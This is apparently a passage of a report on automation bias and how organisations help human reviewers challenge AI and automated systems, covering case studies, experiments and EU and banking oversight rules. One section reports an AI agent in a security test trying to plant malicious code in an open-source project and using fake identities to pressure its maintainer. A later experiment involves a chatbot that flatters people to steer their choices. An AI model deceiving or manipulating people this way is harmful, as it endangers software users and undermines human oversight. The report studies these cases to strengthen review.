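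The UK Post Office scandal shows how dangerous it can be for people when a computer system contradicts them, although this system was not AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The people relying on the software accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. An employee who saw this happen would have had good reason to hesitate before disputing the figures.

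A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth concerns a subtler kind of pressure. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses an AI program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Former patients and the heirs of others sued in 2023, alleging that the company had used the program to deny cover their policies promised. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide.

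If STAT's report is accurate and the goal applied to each patient, employees had almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee could have offset a longer stay with a shorter one.

The courts have not yet decided whether any of this happened. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith proceed. UnitedHealth stated in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the question is whether they did. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

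In the same March 2026 order, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care patients receive. The records go back to November 2017, before the company started using nH Predict, so they may show whether the consequences of disagreeing with the program changed. The company must also produce documents on its AI Review Board's oversight of the program.

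The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase doesn't show that staff were pressured. Employees may have been afraid to disagree with the program, but they may also have agreed with it or followed a stricter company policy.

The case is still at an early stage. In May 2026, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a larger group. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) in August, when the court had still not decided the merits.

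### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A "vehicle operator" sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second at that point, to avoid overreacting to false alarms, and the system did not alert the operator during that second.

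An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. This operator streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip and spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked up one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity at that time. Investigators might have blamed the tablet if they had relied on interviews alone.

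The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and research consistently shows that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Senior people get distracted too. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted missing motorway exits while using the company's Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

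Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the word "complacency" implies the fault lay in the operator's mind, when so many uneventful trips were bound to reduce her vigilance. The objection is reasonable as a case against blaming the operator alone. But watching a television show is more of a choice than letting one's mind wander. The NTSB also criticised how Uber had organised the job.

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat alongside with a laptop and recorded unusual events. In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made recording easier and the change let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to pay attention.

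Skitka's two-person crews did not make significantly fewer errors than students flying alone, so a second operator might not have seen the pedestrian either. But an operator is less likely to watch a television show on a phone when a colleague can see it. In Cymek and colleagues' control-room experiment, people with partners checked less, but they could not see each other's screens. A second operator may therefore be more useful if each can see what the other is doing.

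Uber could also have found out about the phone from the camera it had pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. She had even received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of colleagues, but using a phone while operating a car was grounds for dismissal. Of the 18 operators it caught breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, it dismissed nine and retrained nine. An operator who admitted to using a phone because the job was monotonous would therefore have risked dismissal. Tired operators, however, could go home without being disciplined, as Uber reminded supervisors in a February 2018 memo. This policy is closer to what psychological safety requires, although there is no evidence on whether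 operators used it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched on and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. Because Uber made these changes together, a better safety record afterwards would not show that the second operator caused the improvement.

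A single crash is also weak evidence of how risky it was to use one operator. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. Nobody knows on how many of those trips an operator looked at a phone and nothing happened, or how often two operators both missed a hazard. Uber could have used its recordings to compare how often operators looked away before and after it switched to one operator.

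### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are similar air-defence systems. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire without a human command if the crew sets them to do so. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army taught its crews to rely on the machine, while the Navy gave priority to human judgement.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, partly because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given crews confidence in it.

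During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a crew member confirmed the engagement, so requiring human approval did not prevent the error. A 2005 Defense Science Board review found both human and machine failures.

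On AEGIS ships, several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training document warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction.

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of a possible attack. This was a case of under-reliance, in which people fail to use correct information from a machine, and having several people involved did not prevent it.

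The comparison suggests that training, staffing and default settings can influence how people fail with similar technology, but it does not show which approach is safer. The incidents were 15 years apart, one at sea and the others on land, and Kahn and colleagues chose them because they ended in disaster. The training document dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. It also does little to encourage caution, since it told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if they could not properly identify it and had little time.

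### A maintainer who refused

Incident reports seldom describe a reviewer who made the right decision. One exception is *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), on a cybersecurity test in July 2026. An AI agent with internet access tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project. It created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

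AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Reviewers who are reassured by other people's agreement may need to check that those people are real. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often others would resist the same pressure, because a maintainer who believed the fake accounts might never find out.

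## Tests of measures meant to help reviewers challenge AI

An organisation cannot count on all its reviewers to be as firm as that maintainer, but it can change when reviewers see the AI's answer, what they see alongside it, and what happens to them when they object. Researchers have tested several such changes.

A fair test includes correct AI outputs as well as wrong ones, because a measure that only makes reviewers more suspicious will also lead them to reject more good advice.

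### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means any procedure that makes people think before they accept a machine's answer. In one common version, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement may prompt them to look again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported an early success. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a similar-tasting replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In some conditions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs required participants to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient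 to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. As a rough estimate from the figures, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right. If these estimates held elsewhere, forcing would reduce total errors only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five.

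The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

People who judge first can also abandon a good judgement once they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, the AI's rating contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. Both groups then had to confirm or change the AI's rating. At that step, only 43% of those who had judged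 first chose the right answer, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Few people accepted the wrong rating outright. Of the 74 who judged first, ten ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 settled on "medium". Those 32 would count as overriding the AI, although their final rating was also wrong. A second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer statements. The AI was wrong on three of the cases. Of the people who judged first, 31% gave the right final rating on all three, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

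Agudo and colleagues suggest a different use for the first judgement. The person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and a third person settles any disagreement. In their first experiment, this would have sent at least 66% of the AI's mistakes to the third person, whereas the participants themselves corrected only 43%. But most of the people who judged first would also have triggered at least one needless referral, because only 35% of them were right on both of the cases that the AI got right.

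Doctors did no better in a more recent trial. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the experiment, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, and the researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

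One group of physicians formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer, and the other saw the AI's answer first. In the final block, the AI was always wrong, so physicians had to override it to be right. The group that judged first was right 52% of the time, and the other group was right 65% of the time. With so few physicians, the 13-point gap may be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

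In the final block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, which could have lowered accuracy even without bad advice. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. A system that got worse slowly would give physicians more time to notice, but each change would be harder to see.

One plausible reason for the mixed results is that a first judgement helps only if the reviewer has good grounds for it. A physician who is unsure what a heart murmur sounds like can record an answer and still have no reason to defend it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies.

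When the AI is very accurate, reviewers may do better if they see its answer before giving their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians did about 9 points better when the AI went first. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. The trial provides much less evidence about how physicians respond when the AI is wrong.

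Letting the physician go first also made the AI less independent, because physicians pasted their own answers into the system. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list included the physician's three initial diagnoses. All three appeared in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An AI that has read the reviewer's opinion may repeat it, and the reviewer may take this as confirmation. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI answer before it sees the reviewer's answer.

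### Warnings and case-by-case ratings

*AI Watchdog* tested warnings on 150 people whose chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer their choices. Without a warning, people went along with the chatbot 72% of the time. A warning shown at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63%, not significantly different from either 72% or 54%. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that writing a reply helped, but it was too small to show that replying hurt.

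Participants could also flag messages that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message, and the warning did not measurably change this. An employer who judged the warning by the number of flags would have concluded that it had failed, even though people were making different choices. The experiment measured resistance to bad advice and did not test whether the warning would also make people less willing to follow good advice.

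A general reminder that AI makes mistakes seems to help less. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and the AI was wrong about one type of image. Participants advised by the AI misclassified 32% of those images if they had read a warning and 35% if they hadn't. Those working without the AI misclassified 4%. In a second phase, when nobody had the AI's help, the error rates on the same type of image were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never had the AI. The warning made little difference while the AI was advising people, but it may have made them less likely to repeat its mistake afterwards.

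This would be expected if people already know that an AI can be wrong but don't know when. The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave some physicians that information. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. As in other laboratory studies, errors were far more common than in most workplaces. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

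The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians received both kinds of information together, so the result does not show which one helped. If the lights helped, the approach depends on the other models noticing ChatGPT's errors. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific papers, AI reviewers from three companies repeated each other far more than human reviewers did. If all the models shared an error, the light would be green, and a physician who doubted the answer might dismiss those doubts.

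### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In a group, the problem may be that nobody wants to be the first to disagree. A manager can solve this by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against whatever the group favours. The advocate then risks less by objecting, because everyone knows it is part of the role. In the earlier model of when objecting is worthwhile, the appointment lowers C, the penalty for a mistaken challenge.

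An objection may be easier to ignore when people know that the person raising it was assigned to do so. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing an appointed devil's advocate. They tried three versions of the devil's advocate role, and the sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of them. In a related experiment, they found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may feel that they have dealt with the case against their view after hearing it from someone playing a part.

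Nemeth's groups did not use AI, and the researchers counted ideas instead of corrected errors, but a reviewer who has to accept or reject a diagnosis needs only one good objection. Sincere dissent is also hard to arrange because managers cannot order it. They can choose people who already hold different views, or ask everyone for a written opinion before the discussion to reveal existing disagreements.

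An AI can play devil's advocate without risking its reputation among colleagues. Chiang and colleagues, who had earlier found that groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, tested four versions of an AI devil's advocate in 2024. Two argued against the AI's recommendation and two against the group's majority view, and only one of each pair could hold a conversation. The versions that argued against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups accept the AI's recommendations when they were right and reject them when they were wrong. The advocates mostly added little to people's perceived workload.

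This is encouraging, but an advocate that opposes every recommendation doesn't indicate which ones are wrong. The group still has to judge which of its arguments are good. Members of a hospital panel may be able to do that, but the online workers who predicted reoffending could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones. For people like them, constant objections might just increase the number of overrides.

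Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, propose using the AI to present objections that group members actually hold. A member who disagrees with the group sends the system a private message, which it rewords and posts in the group chat as its own. If nobody has sent an objection, the system makes one up. It posts after about every eight group messages, and a separate component checks that it isn't repeating itself.

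The design addresses two drawbacks of human devil's advocates that Lee and colleagues describe: others may find them insincere, and the role can damage their standing. However, the design may bring back the perception of insincerity. Group members cannot tell whether a message came from a worried colleague or from the software, so they may discount messages from either. In a group of three, they may also guess who sent it. The paper describes the system but reports no test of whether it improves decisions. Lee and colleagues also warn that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases.

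A panel could get some of the same protection more simply by collecting anonymous objections before it meets. Everyone would then know that each objection came from a person who believed it.

### Holding reviewers accountable

Accountability, in these experiments, means expecting to have to answer for one's decisions. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in professional airline pilots flying a simulator with automated aids. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who reported a strong sense of responsibility for their performance and for how they used the automation (internalised accountability) were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

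The researchers could randomly assign the instructions but not how responsible pilots felt, and they examined those feelings only after the main comparison had shown no difference. Pilots who are careful by temperament may both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case an employer who made pilots feel more responsible would not necessarily get them to check more.

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not. The study of professional pilots may have found no such benefit because pilots already feel answerable for the safety of a flight, so a researcher's instruction adds little. That study was also small enough to miss a moderate effect. In Cymek's control-room experiments, people checked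 less when they shared the task in pairs, but individual feedback restored their checking.

Reviewers' willingness to challenge an AI depends a lot on which decisions they have to explain. If a hospital asks its doctors to explain every override but no acceptances, they can easily avoid questions by agreeing with the AI. A compulsory override form has much the same effect as the typed corrections in the emissions experiment, which discouraged both mistaken and justified objections. A hospital could instead draw a random sample of decisions each month, including cases where the doctor agreed with the AI, and ask doctors to explain them all. Doctors would then face both penalties in the earlier model, one for silence (S) and one for a mistaken challenge (C).

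The reasons reviewers give afterwards are imperfect evidence, as Anthropic's analysts showed when they repeated the agent's arguments as their own. Expecting to be asked for reasons may still help if it makes reviewers look at the file.

### Planting known errors

Reviewers of a good AI system can go for weeks without seeing a mistake. Airport security staff have the same problem, because almost no passenger carries a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners learn at once that it was a test, whether they report it or miss it. The airport records how often each screener detects the planted threats.

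Laboratory research explains why this might also improve attention. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of these targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In further experiments in 2007, the researchers found that rarity mostly changed how readily people reported a target, not how well they could tell it from other objects. Several remedies failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback left people readier to report targets when they became rare again.

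A reviewer who weighs the evidence sensibly would behave in much the same way. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in 1,000, and the reviewer objects whenever an error seems more likely than not. To object, the reviewer needs evidence 999 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the organisation plants errors in another 1% of cases, the evidence needs to be only about 90 times as likely. The reviewer will catch more of the AI's own errors but also raise more false alarms about genuine outputs.

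Planted errors make most sense where a challenge causes little disruption, for instance where it leads to a second look instead of an immediate override. At an airport, a false alarm only means that staff open a bag. Planted errors are less attractive if every objection stops a patient's treatment.

The visual search experiments used volunteers and no AI advice. They tested the principle behind threat image projection but did not measure whether it helps airports catch more real weapons. The circuit-board experiment described earlier suggests that the principle also applies to reviewers who check a machine's work, since people who followed a nearly faultless robot missed more defects than people who worked alone. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command did not test whether planting such commands regularly would make people refuse more often.

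The case for planting errors to measure reviewers, as EDPS recommends, is stronger. Neely also recommends that organisations set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Measuring reviewers does not require a huge number of planted errors. Someone who reviews 200 outputs a day, two of them with planted errors, will have seen 50 planted errors after five weeks. If they catch 40, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. That is precise enough to distinguish a fairly careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but not to rank reviewers with similar results.

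A planted error such as an absurd diagnosis is easy to make up and easy to catch, but a reviewer who catches such errors may still miss plausible ones. The system's own past mistakes are better material, provided the reviewers have not seen them. If reviewers see planted errors as a trap set by their manager, they may spend their effort on spotting the tests.

### Training people to speak up

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made the captain understand how urgent it was. Accidents of this kind led airlines to develop crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, divide up work and question each other's decisions, including the captain's.

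Under the two-challenge rule, a co-pilot who sees a danger states the concern, and repeats it if the captain does not respond adequately. If the second challenge also fails, the co-pilot takes control. Hospitals have adapted the rule so that a nurse or junior doctor who has raised a safety concern twice without a proper answer goes to someone more senior. The rule makes persisting less awkward because the junior person is following a procedure instead of making a personal decision to defy the boss.

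Someone reviewing AI output would usually have to challenge a supervisor or the manager responsible for the system. An Allegheny screener who thought a mandatory investigation was a mistake could explain why to the supervisor, explain again if the supervisor just pointed to the score, and then take the case to a named third person. A rule like this works only if the third person exists and has the power to change the decision.

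There is stronger evidence that crew resource management training changes behaviour than that it prevents accidents. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of the training in 2001. Participants generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that an airline would need decades of data to detect an effect, and aircraft and procedures would change in the meantime.

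Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that surgical deaths fell by 18% at 74 American veterans' hospitals that had introduced team training based on crew resource management, and by 7% at 34 that had not yet introduced it. The researchers did not assign hospitals to the training at random, and the programme included briefings and checklists as well as practice in speaking up. The study is reasonable evidence that the programme as a whole reduced deaths, but only weak evidence for the effect of any one part.

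Studies that test training in speaking up on its own have had mixed results. In 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues put trainee anaesthetists through a simulated operation, taught them the two-challenge rule and then tested them in another simulation. The trainees challenged other doctors more effectively the second time, but the study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. In a 2016 randomised experiment by Raemer and colleagues, a workshop on speaking up made no difference to how often experienced anaesthetists spoke up in a simulated operation.

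None of these studies involved reviewers of AI. The training also addresses only part of the problem, because a co-pilot has to notice the fuel gauge before challenging the captain. Lessons on automation bias itself have a similar limit. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, they reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

### Showing the evidence behind a recommendation

An explanation from the AI can help or hinder a reviewer who is trying to find out whether something odd is an error, depending on whether the reviewer can check the explanation. In an experiment described earlier, written reasons made tutors more likely to accept wrong advice. But *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. One was on finding the shortest path through a network, where people can check a claim about a path by adding up its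 steps. The other was on correcting spelling and grammar.

The same studies tested partial explanations, a form of cognitive forcing that leaves some of the work to the user. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations, which gave users all of the material to check, reduced it more.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a real legal task. When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment in the company's favour. In Los Angeles, staff have an average of about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, such as a lawsuit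 filed too late, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

The researchers built an AI assistant that reads the case file, which averages 55 pages, and recommends whether each requirement is satisfied. The assistant extracts quotations and tables, confirms that they appear in the original documents, and only then writes its explanation. This check prevents the AI from inventing a quotation, though it could still misread a genuine one. The reviewer can open the page with the quoted passage highlighted.

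To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students randomly assigned to use the assistant were 5.3 percentage points (6.0%) more accurate than the others and took about 26% less time on each requirement. The unaided students were correct about 88% of the time, the AI alone about 93%, and the students with the AI about 94%. Most of the gain therefore came from the AI's own accuracy, and the students' small advantage over the AI alone was not statistically significant.

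The assistant reduced both mistaken objections and missed defects. Students with the assistant correctly passed 82% of the cases without minor technical defects, compared with 69% for students without it. They also caught 94% of the defects that should have reduced the judgment, compared with 61% without it. For the most serious defects, the share caught rose from 73% to 82%, but there were only 11 of these, so the difference is a single case.

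Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but some over-reliance remained. For several requirements, they accepted wrong recommendations in a few cases that students without the AI had judged correctly. There were more cases in which the AI helped students avoid a mistake of their own.

The experiment compared cited advice with no advice, and no group received the same recommendations without the citations. It therefore cannot show how much the citations contributed to the gain in accuracy or whether they limited over-reliance. Students who trusted the AI blindly would have done almost as well as those who checked every quotation. A third group given the recommendations without citations would have settled both questions, especially if the researchers had planted extra errors in the recommendations.

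Court staff might also use the citations differently, because they know the work better than students do but have less than half the time. Worledge and colleagues point out that even the unaided students had an explicit checklist, which the court does not normally use, and were much stricter than the court had been. The court had rejected none of the 92 audited cases that were chosen because a company had requested judgment, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The assistant might therefore help the court more than it helped the students.

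A citation leads the reviewer to evidence the AI found. If page 12 gives one date for the last payment and page 40 gives another, the AI may quote page 12 accurately and recommend treating the requirement as satisfied. A reviewer who opens only page 12 will confirm the quotation but miss the conflicting date on page 40. Court staff could guard against this by reading the whole file in a random sample of cases, including some that the AI had passed.

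## What laws, regulators and organisations require

Several laws require human review of certain AI decisions, and regulators have published guidance on who should carry it out. Most of these rules deal with reviewers' powers and training. Few require anyone to show that the reviewers catch errors, and no law specifically requires employers to plant errors or collect anonymous objections.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

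The EU AI Act has unusually detailed rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and decisions on public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the provider's side. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must also enable the deployer's reviewers to:

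- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The rule on automation bias requires only awareness. In experiments, general warnings and lessons on automation bias have had limited effects, so a reviewer could be fully aware of the problem and still miss most errors. The duty also falls on the provider, who has no control over how many cases per hour the deployer gives each reviewer.

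Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Otherwise, they can organise their staff as they like.

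Neither article defines "authority" or "support". If Allegheny County were in the EU, a lawyer could argue that a screener who needs a supervisor's approval to screen out a high-risk report lacks the authority to override the tool. The county could reply that the screener and the supervisor oversee the tool together. Support plausibly includes enough time to check a case, but the Act sets no minimum time.

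### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

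If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, two people who err independently will both confirm 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the formula for pairs of reviewers gives about 14%. Requiring them to check "separately" should help to keep the correlation down, but the same blurred photograph may still mislead both of them.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

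Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires reviewers with different backgrounds or ways of thinking. Article 95 comes closest by encouraging voluntary codes of conduct on matters such as diversity in development teams, but those teams build AI rather than check it. With so little evidence on mixed panels, a legal requirement for them would be hard to justify at present.

### When the rules apply

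As of December 2026, neither article is in application. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a set of amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
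| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Older systems in the private sector are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a system counts as old if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date. A public authority might therefore install an older model in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply.

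The amendments cite delays in preparing the technical standards for how providers should comply. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

A more general duty on AI literacy already applies, but it has become weaker. Organisations used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

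### Effective challenge in banks

American bank regulators have been asking who is fit to challenge a model since before the current wave of AI. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depends on three things:

- **Incentives:** challengers should be separate from the people who developed the model, and the bank's pay and culture should support them.
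- **Competence:** they need the technical skill to find faults.
- **Influence:** they need formal authority, standing in the organisation and backing from senior managers, so that someone acts on what they find.

The AI Act also requires competence and authority, but its two articles on oversight do not mention incentives. A deployer could give a reviewer full power to override the system but base their bonus on how few cases they delay. In the earlier model of when objecting is worthwhile, such a bonus gives the reviewer more to lose from every challenge.

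Effective challenge mainly targets the model, whereas much oversight research concerns individual outputs. A bank's validator might ask whether a credit model works for self-employed people and never see a loan application.

In April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, but the three conditions for it are now expertise, independence, and organisational standing and influence. Incentives appear in a separate passage on conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that arise from poor model management.

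The revised guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI, which it excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a model that scores loan applicants, but banks must work out suitable controls themselves for a chatbot that writes a memo recommending a loan.

Regulators have begun to fill this gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that regulatory agencies would ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). Its separate framework for bank examiners covers what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in work such as credit decisions and fraud detection, and has sections on human-in-the-loop controls and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group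 for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, has also published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

The Bank of England's model-risk principles, published in 2023 and in effect since May 2024, also call for independent and effective challenge. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They differ from the American guidance in two relevant ways. The bank must make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk, which gives that person a career reason to listen to the challengers. The definition of a model also includes qualitative outputs, with no exclusion for generative AI. A British bank would therefore struggle to argue that the memo-writing chatbot falls outside the principles altogether, though they give little detail on how to validate one.

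### When human involvement counts as meaningful

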